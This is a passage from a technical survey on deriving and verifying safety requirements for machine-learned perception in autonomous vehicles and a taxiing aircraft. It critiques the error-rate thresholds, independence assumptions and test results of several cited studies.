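Gauerhof and colleagues restrict their car to UK roads in daylight. Outside this operational design domain, the car switches to a fail-safe mode or hands control to the driver, so the detector doesn't have to work at night. The restriction makes the other requirements easier to meet, but the system must detect when the car leaves the domain. Shahbeigi and Hawkins list this detection as a new kind of function that developers must specify. For the pedestrian detector, the requirement might be: "When fog exceeds the stated density, the detector signals within half a second that its output is unreliable."

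Under a related requirement, the detector must report low confidence on images unlike those used in training. Neither requirement helps when the detector misses a child on a clear day inside the domain, because it may not report the child and so may give no confidence score to act on. Both requirements also need a limit on refusals, because a detector that refused every image would never be wrong. Analysts could allow, for example, one refusal per 1,000 frames inside the domain.

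### From a vehicle's safety target to a lane detector

Whatever form a requirement takes, its threshold should follow from what the whole system needs. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (2025), Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York try to derive thresholds this way for a car that keeps itself in the centre of a highway lane. A trained model finds the lane markings in camera images, a tracker uses them to estimate the car's sideways position, and a controller steers.

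| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | The position error may stay above 0.66 m for at most 143 frames in a row, and the chance of breaking this limit is capped at 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour; the tracker may extrapolate from old detections for at most 0.94 s |
| Lane detection | Fewer than 94 consecutive frames without a detected marking; limits on errors in detecting and placing markings |
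| Trained model | Accuracy at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995, mean squared position error below 0.66 |

The upper steps are based on a simple scenario in which a car 1.8 metres wide drives at a constant 31 metres per second in a lane 3.7 metres wide and never overtakes. Shahbeigi and colleagues divide the permitted failure probability using published failure rates for components of autonomous vehicles.

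The last step, from the component to the model, is the hardest to follow. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that errors tend to persist, with the probability of an error growing by a factor of 1.05 from frame to frame. They require the probability of 143 wrong frames in a row to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and calculate that at most 2.7% of frames may be wrong, which means an accuracy of 0.973. They then settle on 0.889, which allows four times as many errors. They justify this by other safeguards in the vehicle and by test results, but give no details of either.

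The calculation appears to have two flaws with opposite effects. First, the 2.7% can be reproduced only by letting the growing probability exceed 1, which happens at the 76th frame. Capping it at 1 would allow many more errors. Second, the 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ applies to a single run of 143 frames, while the vehicle's target is per hour. If 94 frames take 0.94 seconds, the camera records 360,000 frames an hour, and a run of errors could start at any of them. With both corrections, the model of error growth would allow errors in about 17% of frames, so an accuracy of 0.889 would be enough after all. But this result depends heavily on the factor of 1.05, for which the study gives no data.

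For the recall and precision thresholds, Shahbeigi and colleagues must instead be treating frames as independent, because they calculate that the model may report no marking in at most 79.8% of frames, and 0.798⁹⁴ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They combine the 79.8% limit with the 2.7% limit on errors to get a recall of 0.910 and a precision of 0.995. A model that only just met both thresholds would stay within the 2.7% limit only if fewer than about 29% of frames contained a marking. If 90% did, as seems more likely on a highway, missed markings alone would make 8% of frames wrong.

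The position requirement loses the most. At the perception level, 0.66 metres is a maximum that the error may exceed only briefly. At the model level, 0.66 becomes a limit on the mean squared error, which is measured in square metres. A model that placed every marking 0.8 metres from its true position would have a mean squared error of 0.64 and would pass, even though its error exceeded 0.66 metres in every frame.

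Shahbeigi and colleagues state that probabilities can't cover systematic failures, where a certain kind of input makes the model fail every time. They require developers to eliminate such failures, and to repeat the safety process if validation finds a reproducible one. They also divide the operational design domain into parts by condition, such as sun and rain, and attach the performance requirements to each part until the parts cover the whole domain.

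The study concludes that each requirement on the model is measurable and traceable to the vehicle's safety target. The requirements are traceable in that a reader can follow the derivation and find its weak steps, which nobody could do with the law enforcement team's thresholds. Traceability doesn't mean that meeting the four thresholds would make the car safe. The study leaves the full derivations to a later paper and doesn't report testing a detector against the requirements. BSI, the British standards body, has published a comparable worked example for recognising traffic signs, based on ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles.

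### Measured performance in the goal graph

M3S (Multi-view Modeling Framework for ML Systems) links goals to test results after each round of training. Analysts describe the system in six connected models, one of which is a KAOS goal graph. They enter minimum values for measures such as recall at the leaf goals for a trained model. A tool fetches the latest test results, colours each leaf by whether the trained model meets the minimum, and traces failures up to the goals they affect.

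Unlike the York study, M3S does not calculate its thresholds from a target for the whole system. The colours show that a parent goal is at risk, but not how often it would fail. Shahbeigi and Hawkins make a related criticism of an earlier version, that it linked elements of the different models without explaining why. The two approaches would work well together, since a York-style calculation could supply the thresholds and M3S could check them whenever the model changed.

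The developers tried M3S on a classifier for 43 types of German traffic sign. Some of their requirements limit a particular confusion, such as reading a 60 km/h sign as 80. Such limits are a useful addition to the other forms because an average gives that error the same weight as reading 80 as 60, which is usually less dangerous.

In an experiment, 13 people worked in four groups to choose and improve a classifier. Two groups used M3S, and two used written requirements and a command line. Both M3S groups produced a classifier that met every threshold. The other two groups' classifiers misread 60 as 80 more often than the limit allowed, but did better on measures such as accuracy and recall. In the first task, the M3S groups spent about three minutes operating the tools and the others more than ten, but the M3S groups spent almost twice as long in discussion. Four groups are too few to show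 that M3S caused the difference.

In the developers' case study, none of the three original classifiers met all the thresholds, and neither did two improved versions of the best one. The developers then examined the misclassified images and judged that many were of too poor quality for the conditions the car was meant to drive in. They suggested fitting better cameras or removing the worst images from the test. Removing them is reasonable if the operational design domain already excludes such conditions. Otherwise, the leaf requirement would pass because the test had become easier, although the car would still encounter the same signs on the road.

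## How component error rates combine into system reliability

Analysts calculate how often a parent goal fails by combining the error rates measured at its leaves. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde's propagation rules mostly combine them by multiplying, which is correct only if the leaves fail independently. Trained models often don't fail independently, because the fog or darkness that causes one error tends to cause others.

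### Two meanings of independence

Two events are statistically independent if knowing whether one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. Then, and only then,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

In general, the second factor has to be P(B given A), the probability of B in those cases where A has happened.

Logical independence is a much weaker condition than statistical independence. Two statements are logically independent if the truth of one doesn't settle whether the other is true. "It is raining in Brussels" and "it is raining in Antwerp" are logically independent, since either city can have rain without the other. They are not statistically independent, because rain in one makes rain in the other far more likely.

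Cailliau and van Lamsweerde justify multiplication with their Proposition 2, which states that the subgoals of a complete, consistent and minimal refinement are independent. They call two goals dependent if all the behaviours that satisfy one of them also satisfy the other, or all violate it. The proof takes a parent G with dependent subgoals G1 and G2 and looks at the two cases:

1. Every behaviour that satisfies G1 also satisfies G2. Then G1 alone is enough for G, so the refinement is not minimal. (The printed proof has G2 alone here, but the argument needs G1.)
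2. Every behaviour that satisfies G1 violates G2. Then no behaviour satisfies both, so the refinement is not consistent.

The argument shows that the two subgoals are logically independent, meaning that neither entails or excludes the other. This rules out only P(G2 given G1) values of exactly 0 or 1. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde also assume statistical independence, P(G1 given G2) = P(G1), and multiply the subgoals' probabilities on that basis, but the proof does not support this assumption.

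Fog provides a counterexample. Suppose that at a junction a car must report both the pedestrians and the colour of the traffic light, and that a separate trained model is responsible for each. The refinement is complete, consistent and minimal. Suppose also that 1% of journeys take place in fog, where each model fails half the time, and that in clear weather each fails once in 1,000 times. Even if the two models fail independently once the weather is known, they don't fail independently overall:

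| | Product of the average rates | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 98.81% | 99.05% |
| Both models wrong | 0.0036% | 0.25% |

Each model is wrong in 0.6% of cases on average. But when the pedestrian detector is wrong, the traffic-light model is also wrong in 42% of cases, because most of the detector's errors occur in fog.

### When multiplying is cautious and when it is reckless

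The junction needs both models to be right, so the product slightly underestimates its reliability, which is the safer error. This happens whenever a goal needs all its subgoals and they tend to succeed or fail together. If they tended to fail at different times, the product would be too high, but only slightly as long as failures were rare. For two subgoals with probabilities p and q, the chance that both succeed is never below p + q − 1. The last step of the ambulance calculation multiplied 0.98 by 0.947 to get 0.928, and the worst possible dependence would give 0.927.

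If the two models instead backed each other up, with one using a camera and the other a laser scanner to detect the same pedestrian, the car would miss the pedestrian only when both failed. Multiplying their error rates would give a probability of 0.0036% for this, which is about 70 times too low.

The ambulance model has such a backup for reaching crews at the station. Its success probability of 0.995 is correct only if the fax (0.90) and the phone (0.95) fail independently. In the worst case, the fax works only when the phone does, so it adds nothing and the probability is 0.95. The top goal's probability would then fall from 0.928 to about 0.902, and the shortfall from the 95% standard would more than double. A shared telephone line makes some dependence likely. If the line is down 3% of the time and the remaining faults are independent, the backup works with probability 0.969.

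Even if Proposition 2 were true of statistical independence, it wouldn't apply to a refinement with a backup, because such a refinement isn't minimal. Falsely assuming independence does the most harm when there is a backup.

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde do state the condition of statistical independence for obstacles, and they suggest replacing a dependent pair with three obstacles: only the first problem occurs, only the second occurs, or both occur. They call these three independent, but the obstacles are mutually exclusive, so an analyst should add their probabilities instead of using the product rule. The suggestion is still useful because the analyst has to estimate how often both problems occur together. For the ambulance station, that means counting the occasions when neither fax nor phone got through.

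### Two protections and one sensor

Sometimes the goal graph reveals the dependence. Suppose the mine in Letier and van Lamsweerde's example protects miners from rising water in two ways. A pump starts when the water is high, and an alarm tells the miners to leave if the level becomes critical. Each fails one time in 100, so multiplying the two rates gives one double failure in 10,000.

Now suppose that both take their reading from a single water sensor, which accounts for half the failures of each. When the sensor fails, the pump stays off and the alarm stays silent. The probability that both protections fail is then

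P(sensor fails) + P(sensor works) × P(pump fails anyway) × P(alarm fails anyway)

which comes to about 1 in 200. The second term hardly matters, so a better pump or a louder alarm would achieve almost nothing, while a second sensor could achieve a lot.

An analyst who refines both protections down to goals for single agents will reach the same accuracy goal under each, that the reading matches the water level. The duplicate leaf shows that both protections depend on the same reading, so the calculation should count its failure once. Fog produces no duplicate leaf because it belongs to no agent, and it appears in the graph only if somebody has recorded it as an obstacle to both goals.

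### A budget for the pedestrian detector

A single component can also serve as its own backup if it gets several chances at the same task. Suppose a car is allowed to fail to brake in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters with a pedestrian, and the controller and brakes account for 1 in 100,000. The detector may then miss at most 9 in 100,000. This subtraction works even if the failures aren't independent, because the chance that at least one part fails is never more than the sum of the separate chances.

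Suppose also that the camera takes ten frames while there is still time to stop, and that one report is enough to trigger the brakes. The detector then fails only if it misses the pedestrian in all ten frames. If it misses 10% of frames and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is 0.1¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion. On this reasoning, that probability is almost a million times lower than it needs to be, and a miss rate of 39% per frame would be good enough.

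But the ten frames show the same person in the same light, a fraction of a second apart. Suppose that one encounter in 1,000 is hard, such as a child in thick fog, and that the detector misses 90% of frames in hard encounters. It misses all ten frames with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Hard encounters alone therefore cause about 3.5 misses per 10,000 encounters, nearly four times the budget. The average miss rate per frame can still be 10%, because few frames come from hard encounters.

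| Encounters | Average miss rate per frame | Missed encounters |
|---|---|---|
| All alike | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 hard | 10% | 3.5 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 hard, the rest perfect | 0.09% | 3.5 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 4,000 hard | 10% | 0.9 in 10,000 |

The third row poses the biggest problem for setting requirements by averages. A team could cut the average miss rate by a factor of more than 100 and save almost nobody, because all the improvement would be in encounters the detector already handled. In the fourth row, the average is unchanged, but the detector is just within its budget.

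If the miss rate m varies between encounters, the share of encounters missed is the average of m¹⁰, which is at least the tenth power of the average m. Extra frames therefore help less than one would expect from the average miss rate. With a 90% miss rate in hard encounters, the car would need 23 frames to meet the budget. If the detector missed hard pedestrians in every frame, no number of frames would be enough.

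All these figures are invented, but they show why a requirement should limit missed encounters and not just missed frames. Requiring the component to miss all ten frames in at most 9 of 100,000 encounters takes far more testing to check than requiring it to miss at most 10% of frames, but only the first usefully limits missed encounters, and it does so whatever the dependence between frames. A compromise is to limit the per-frame miss rate in each condition and also limit how common the hard conditions may be, though this still assumes that frames are independent within a condition.

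### Replacing the camera and network with a table

In the braking example, a missed frame doesn't affect the next one, but a steering error moves the vehicle, and the new position affects the chance of another error. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculates system reliability for such a case, an experimental Boeing system that keeps a plane on the centre line of a taxiway.

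The system's network, TaxiNet, takes a camera image and estimates the plane's distance from the centre line and its heading. A controller then steers left, right or straight on. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and must not turn more than 35 degrees away from it. Nobody can write a usable formula for everything a camera might see, so Păsăreanu and colleagues removed both the camera and the network from the model. They replaced them with a table that gives, for each true state of the plane, the probability of each possible estimate. The table has five bands for position and three for heading, and its entries come from running the network on 11,108 labelled images. For heading, it reads:

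| True heading | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

A probabilistic model checker then combines the table with simple models of the controller and the plane, and calculates the probability of an event over all possible runs of the combined model. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the model checker PRISM, which took less than 0.1 seconds for a run of 30 steps.

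Calculating the first two steps by hand shows what the method adds to a plain error rate. When the plane is on the centre line and heading straight, the controller has a 27% chance of wrongly steering it right, mostly because the network misclassifies its heading as left. The plane is then right of the line and heading right, and the controller has a 3.7% chance of steering right again and exceeding the heading limit. The combined probability is about 1%. The controller also has a 12% chance of wrongly steering left at the first step, but only about a 0.004% chance of then steering left again, because the network almost always classifies a left heading correctly. Two wrong steers to the right are therefore nearly 2,000 times as likely as two to the left, a difference that the network's overall heading accuracy of 70% doesn't reveal.

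Multiplying 27% by 3.7% is valid in the model because 3.7% is the probability of an error in the state that the first error created. This still assumes that nothing else carries over from one step to the next. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test images are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the model draws a new estimate from the table at every step. If low sun caused the first misreading, it would probably still be present at the next step, and 3.7% would be too low.

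The model contains two further simplifications. It treats errors in position and heading as independent, although a single table covering both would avoid this. It also treats successive image rejections as independent. The model includes a guard that rejects suspicious images and takes another, stopping the plane after a set number of rejections in a row. The guard rejected 17.9% of the test images, and heading accuracy on the rest rose to 76%. If three rejections stop the plane, the model gives a probability of 0.179³, or 0.6%, that any one attempt ends in a stop. The real figure could be much higher, because a smear on the lens could cause the guard to reject every retake.

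The table's entries are also estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues used another tool to calculate confidence intervals for the result, but within two hours it could only calculate them for horizons up to four. For these intervals they left out transitions that never occurred in the data, which treats those transitions as impossible.

### Deriving the detector's requirement from the controller

The table gives the system's reliability with a given network. A designer who has no network yet needs to know what a network must get right for the system to be safe. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) derived this automatically for the same taxiing system. In KAOS terms, they knew the parent goal, the controller's requirement and the domain properties, and solved for the missing subgoal.

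1. They first checked that the plane never breaks its limits when every estimate is correct, so that any remaining danger comes from perception.
2. They then let the estimates be anything at all and found every sequence that leads to a violation.
3. They worked backwards from each violation to the last estimate that could have prevented it, and marked that estimate as forbidden.
4. All the sequences that remain form the weakest assumption on the camera and network.

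The assumption is "weakest" in the sense that a network keeps the plane safe if and only if it satisfies the assumption. The method is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning, in which engineers prove that one part of a system works as long as the other part meets a stated assumption. The assumption can be much smaller than the model of the controller and plane. With three bands for position, the model has 99 states and the assumption on the network's outputs has seven. With 101 bands, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301, and the calculation takes 82 seconds.

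Păsăreanu and colleagues also extract rules for single images, which are easier to test. For example, if the plane is right of the line and heading right, three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable because they all make the controller steer left. These are the correct estimate and two wrong ones, "centre, heading right" and "right of the line, heading straight".

The study's error rates show how far these rules depart from ordinary accuracy. When the plane is right of the line and heading right, both parts of the estimate are correct in 31% of cases, and the estimate is acceptable in 74%. When the plane is left of the line and heading left, both parts are also correct in 31% of cases, but the estimate is acceptable in 97%. These percentages assume that position and heading errors are independent, as the study's probabilistic model does. The network would score the same in both states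 under an accuracy requirement, although it is far more dangerous in the first.

The assumption involves no probabilities, so the guarantee holds however errors cluster, but a single forbidden sequence violates the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated the probability that a real network would violate the version that uses only the network's outputs. The probability approached 1 as runs got longer, though more slowly for the more accurate of two networks. The derived assumption is therefore more useful as a list of the errors that matter than as a condition a network could satisfy forever. An engineer who wants a reliability figure still has to estimate probabilities and consider how errors depend on each other.

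### Bright and dark taxiways

Several of the same researchers later tackled one source of dependence directly. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided the taxiway images into bright and dark ones and found that TaxiNet estimated heading correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. They built a separate table for each condition, and a third from the pooled images for comparison. They then calculated the probability that the plane breaks its limits during two phases of 20 steps each, if it has at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and heading straight:

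| Lighting in the two phases | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 |
| Pooled | 0.307 |

Pooling error rates across lighting conditions treats the lighting as if it were randomly chosen again at every step, when it actually stays roughly constant during a run. The resulting figure therefore doesn't describe any actual run. It is ten times too high for a plane that taxis only in good light and little more than half the true figure for one that taxis only in the dark.

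The pooled figure is still a reasonable average. If the images are the same as in the 2023 study, the accuracy figures imply that about 43% of them were bright. A plane that taxied entirely in bright light on 43% of its runs and entirely in the dark on the rest would fail on about 33% of all runs, close to the pooled 31%. Clustering changes the overall figure only slightly here because failure is so common in the dark. In the detector budget, it changed the result by a factor of millions because missing ten independent frames was so unlikely.

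The network also makes a systematic error on the dark images. When the plane was on the line and heading straight, the network reported that it was heading left in 621 images and was correct in 499. The 2023 controller responds to that mistake by steering the plane off course. When the plane was left of the line and heading straight, the network gave the same wrong answer, "centre, heading left", 765 times and was correct 125 times. This mistake is harmless because the controller steers right whether the network gives the wrong answer or the correct one.

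Watson and colleagues also tested a simulated model race car that senses the track with a laser scanner. They built a separate table for each type of track segment. The probability of a crash or a timeout was 0.338 on four left turns in a row and 0.514 on a right turn, two straights and a left turn. No fixed failure rate per segment could produce both numbers. The result depends on the car's position and heading when it reaches the left turn, so they carry both over from one segment to the next.

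They also give a rule for when the order of conditions is unknown. The analyst looks for a limit ε on the failure probability and a condition on the plane's state that meet two requirements. From any start that satisfies the condition, each phase fails with probability at most ε, and if it doesn't fail, the plane again satisfies the condition at the end. Then k phases in any order fail with probability at most

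1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

This bound doesn't require independence between phases, although it looks like the formula for independent failures, because ε limits the failure probability of each phase given that all earlier ones succeeded. Avoiding the independence assumption makes the bound loose. For any mixture of bright and dark, ε is 0.306, so the bound already reaches 67% after three phases.

Within a phase, each estimate is still assumed to be independent of earlier ones, given the lighting and the plane's state. Tyre marks that confuse the network for ten steps in a row would break this assumption even in good light.

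### Intervals and worst cases

Other recent methods replace each error rate with an interval. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) calculates a confidence interval for every entry in the table and uses a model checker to find the worst case within those intervals. In its synthetic test, an agent steers towards a target whose position it can only estimate. With 95% confidence in the intervals, the guaranteed minimum probability of success ranged from 0.69 for the most distant start to 0.84 for the nearest. Such bounds can be very cautious. In a related comparison, the guaranteed minimum was 0.58, but the agent reached the target in practically every run. The bounds also depend on how finely the analyst divides the space. In one comparison, reducing the width of the squares from one unit to half a unit raised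 the guarantee from 0.036 to 0.9998.

Peper and colleagues add a check for new surroundings, in which they collect fresh data and calculate the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals. This probability was between 0.65 and 0.78 when nothing had changed, and 0 when they had shifted the estimates enough to cut the success rate to about 50% or less. They left out smaller shifts because they couldn't classify them with certainty. They take the median probability over all the agent's positions, so nearly half of the positions could fit badly without lowering the result much. Their theorem covers only the most conservative version of the check, which uses the worst position instead of the median.

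An interval wide enough to include the error rate in fog could protect against clustered errors, because the model checker may choose a bad value at every step and so cover a whole run in fog. But these intervals measure only the uncertainty due to limited data, so with more images they shrink towards the average rate and exclude the rate in fog. The system model of Peper and colleagues also redraws the environment at every step.

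Scarbro and Mangal use similar intervals while the system is running in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026). Their program tracks how likely each true state is, given all the outputs so far, and blocks an action unless it is probably safe for every set of error rates within the intervals. They report that it improved safety over existing methods on four simulated tasks, including TaxiNet. The version with a guarantee is practical only for the smaller models, and a faster version based on sampling has no guarantee.

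Their tables give error rates for each true state, so they remain valid when a new controller takes the plane to different places. But each output is still modeled as depending only on the current state and not on earlier errors, which can make the program overconfident. Suppose the program used the pedestrian detector with the 10% miss rate, a pedestrian is present on one approach in 100, and the detector never gives false alarms. After ten frames without a report, the program would estimate the chance of a pedestrian at about 1 in a trillion. If one encounter in 1,000 is hard, as in the budget above, the true chance is about 3.5 in a million. Using an interval of 9% to 11% for the miss rate would hardly help, because even at 11% the program's estimate would be only about 3 in a trillion.

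Two further methods calculate the set of states that the system could reach. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) aims for sets that contain the true state with high confidence over random starting points and perception errors. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the camera with a stochastic model whose random inputs represent everything in the scene that the system's state doesn't determine. Its verification procedure bounds the observations that any of these inputs could produce at each step. The bound therefore covers ten bad images in a row without assuming that errors are independent, provided that the model can produce images that bad. It doesn't cover fog if the model was trained only on images from clear days.

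## Treating learned failures as obstacles to goals

A reliability calculation leaves out conditions such as fog until someone notices that they matter. With a trained model, people often notice only when a test fails, and a failed test is a single event, such as one involving a particular child on a particular street in particular weather. Analysts need a more general condition, such as "the pedestrian is small", before they can estimate its probability or address it. Bennaceur and colleagues designed their framework REAL (Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn – and Fail) to turn failed tests into such conditions and then to choose repairs.

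### From a failed run to an obstacle

REAL is a cycle. For the braking system it works like this:

1. Analysts write a grammar that defines the possible scenarios. Each one combines an actor, an environment and a behaviour, for example a child, 50% fog and crossing from left to right.
2. A search program generates scenarios from the grammar, and a driving simulator runs them. The program favours scenarios in which the car hits someone, brakes late or brakes for no reason, and it breeds new scenarios from those.
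3. Analysts discard failures in scenarios that the system was never meant to handle.
4. They group the remaining failures by what they have in common.
5. They name each group as an obstacle and link it to the goal or domain property that it undermines.
6. They change the training data, the model, the surrounding system or the requirement, and test again.

Because the search favours failures, the share of failed runs is no guide to how often the car would fail in traffic.

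Bennaceur and colleagues did the grouping by hand, which they acknowledge won't scale. *Dynasto* (2026), a testing method that Bennaceur helped develop, automates this step. On each of two driving systems, it grouped about 200 distinct failures into about 12 patterns, such as unsafe lane changes. The researchers then watched videos from the groups and confirmed that the car's own driving was at fault.

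An obstacle's name matters because it suggests a repair. Bennaceur and colleagues named one obstacle "pedestrian size too small" after the car repeatedly failed to brake for children. If the cause is that children take up few pixels, a sharper camera should help. If the detector has trouble with children's proportions, it needs more training pictures of children. Engineers could distinguish these causes by testing whether the detector also misses an adult who is far enough away to look as small as the child. The reported experiment on distance doesn't distinguish them. The car failed at short range, where pedestrians look largest, which might suggest that pixel count isn't the cause, but the failures could also be due to having less time to brake.

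These obstacles also differ from classical ones, which rule out a goal given the facts about the world. A traffic jam, for example, makes an ambulance late whichever software dispatched it. But a pedestrian's small size doesn't rule out detection, since the same system braked for children after retraining. "Pedestrian size too small" is therefore an obstacle for one version of one detector, so analysts need to record that version with the obstacle and test again after every update.

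### Failures outside the domain

REAL passes a failure on to the goal model only if two conditions hold:

D(θ), S ⊭ R and Φ(D(θ)) = true

Here θ stands for the settings of one scenario, such as the fog density, and Φ is a test of whether the scenario is admissible. Bennaceur and colleagues call a failure "valid" if its scenario passes this test and "spurious" if it doesn't.

*Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (Jodat, Chandar and colleagues, 2023) also uses the term "spurious failure". One of its examples is an autopilot that must reach a chosen altitude within 500 seconds in calm air. In some failed simulations, the pilot had kept the nose down and the throttle almost closed for the first 300 seconds. The researchers' program uses the results of many simulations to learn rules that describe such failures. Here they could check the rule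 against the aircraft's handbook, which confirms that a climb needs a raised nose and enough throttle. The failures therefore revealed no fault in the autopilot.

This argument depends on the handbook. Given the braking results, the same program could learn the highly accurate rule "if the pedestrian is a child, the test fails". A rule's accuracy shows only that it predicts failures, not that the tests were unfair, so Jodat and colleagues have experts review every rule.

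Φ also mixes two reasons for excluding a scenario. Analysts can delete a run in which a simulated pedestrian walks through a parked car, because that can't happen. Extreme fog can happen, even if the car isn't supposed to drive in it. Jodat and colleagues point out that systems still need safeguards against inputs that violate their assumptions. A failure in extreme fog may not justify retraining the detector, but somebody still has to keep the car from driving in such fog, and the goal graph should include that responsibility.

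### Three ways to restore the entailment

A valid failure shows that D and S together don't guarantee R. Suppose that tests show a car braking for every adult and for no child. The requirement R is that the car brakes whenever a pedestrian crosses, and both adults and children cross. Any of three changes makes the deduction valid again:

| What changes | New statement | What then follows |
|---|---|---|
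| The specification, to S′ | The car brakes whenever an adult or a child crosses | The car brakes for every pedestrian |
| The requirement, to R′ | The car must brake whenever an adult crosses | The car meets the new requirement |
| The domain, to D″ | Only adults cross | The car brakes for every pedestrian |

There is no logical reason to prefer one of these changes to another, but only changing the specification protects children on real streets. Changing the requirement at least makes it explicit that the system no longer has to protect them. Changing the domain leaves the original requirement as written, so someone who reads only the requirement wouldn't learn that the car doesn't brake for children.

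Bennaceur and colleagues use S more broadly than Zave and Jackson, to include the training data, the learned model and the control software. This blurs the useful distinction between a component that fails to meet its subgoal and a refinement that is wrong. If the detector's subgoal is to report every crossing pedestrian and it misses a child, the detector has failed, but the refinement may still be correct. Retraining might fix the detector, but it wouldn't fix a gap in the refinement, such as the omission of stopping distance.

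### The braking experiments

Bennaceur and colleagues tested the braking system in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The detector was YOLOv5s, a small version of a widely used object detector, trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs.

| What they varied | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, clothing, direction and place (baseline) | 25 | Detection of both adults and children was unreliable |
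| Adult or child | Not reported | The car consistently failed to brake for children; adult detection was fairly stable |
| Distance and direction | 15 per combination and type of pedestrian | Failures at short distance |
| Brightness and contrast of clothing | 15 per type of pedestrian | Late braking for at least one brightly dressed adult; children still unreliable |
| 50% fog | 5 per type of pedestrian | Children consistently missed; adults sometimes detected late |

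They then tried four repairs to S:

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger model (YOLOv5m) | Mean average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55; processing time rose from 5.62 to 7.22 ms; late braking continued at short distance |
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of children | Collisions in the scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather |
| Retraining on 50 hand-labelled failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%; the failures with children and fog remained |
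| Cautious braking | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs); the car stopped every time for brightly dressed adults |

Mean average precision is a standard score for object detectors. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects, locates them accurately and raises fewer false alarms. Fine-tuning also fixed the failures in 50% fog. Finally, Bennaceur and colleagues revised the requirements and the domain by adding limits on visibility, latency and confidence, but they give no figure for the visibility limit.

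Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the larger model's late braking to its extra processing time. That time is 1.6 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 2 centimetres. By comparison, a camera that takes 30 frames a second captures one every 33 milliseconds, and the car covers 46 centimetres in that time. The added latency alone could change the outcome only in runs decided by a few centimetres. The larger model may have needed more frames to become confident, or the heavier load may have slowed the whole simulation, since all the experiments ran on one laptop. A log of when each detection and brake command occurred would help to identify the cause. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a different drawback of changing the model and its thresholds. The car missed fewer pedestrians but braked unnecessarily more often.

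The fine-tuning result is the most impressive, but the training examples came from CARLA, the same simulator used for the tests. *CARLA-BSP* (Wielgosz, López and Riaz, 2023) describes the source dataset, which uses two child skeletons, one for each sex, with various clothes, hairstyles and skin colours. The original detector had been trained on photographs and was unreliable even for simulated adults, so some of the improvement may come from adapting to how CARLA draws people. The result shows that the detector can learn to find children in CARLA, but engineers would have to test it on real images to see whether it finds more real children. They should also check that it still recognises adults as well as before.

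The failed attempt with 50 examples is weak evidence about small updates in general. Bennaceur and colleagues trained on about 45 of them and kept the rest for validation and testing. The 1,000 examples also came from a different source, which may partly explain the different results.

Cautious braking left the detector unchanged. The car began to brake gently when the detector was 30% confident of a pedestrian, and braked fully above 85%. It avoided a collision in 23 of 25 runs, so the original detector must usually have detected the child, but with too little confidence for the original controller to act. Much of the apparent failure to detect the child came from a poor match between the detector's confidence and the controller's threshold.

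This repair probably causes more false alarms. The original system already braked unnecessarily, and the goal graph includes a goal of smooth braking, which emergency braking obstructs. Bennaceur and colleagues don't report how often the cautious car braked unnecessarily, so we can't tell whether the repair would be acceptable in traffic.

The samples are also small. Two collisions in 25 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 26% for the true collision rate. The original fog experiment had only five runs per type of pedestrian. If the retest was the same size, a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 50%.

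Bennaceur and colleagues conclude that the braking system needed coordinated changes at several levels, not just more data. But more data alone eliminated the collisions with children in normal weather and the failures in fog. The results for brightly dressed adults support the conclusion better, since the only reported success came with cautious braking.

They also say that the results don't separate the effect of REAL from the effect of the repairs. An engineer who saw a car repeatedly hit children could have thought of adding pictures of children without drawing a goal graph. No second team tried to fix the system without REAL, and no outside stakeholders took part. The experiments show that a team can carry out the steps on a small example and keep a record that links each repair to a goal, but they don't show whether this leads to better repairs.

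### When narrowing the domain is legitimate

An engineer who can't fix a failure can instead exclude the conditions in which it occurs. This is often right, as when fog is so thick that the images contain no trace of a pedestrian and it would be false to promise that the car works. Writing the limit down also lets drivers and regulators object to it.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) recommends using measured failures to define the conditions in which a perception system can operate safely. In one of its cases, the system performed badly on a stop sign under full cloud, extreme rain, significant fog and a low sun, with a tree in the way. This case shows that the operating conditions need a limit, but engineers would have to vary the conditions one at a time to learn which to exclude.

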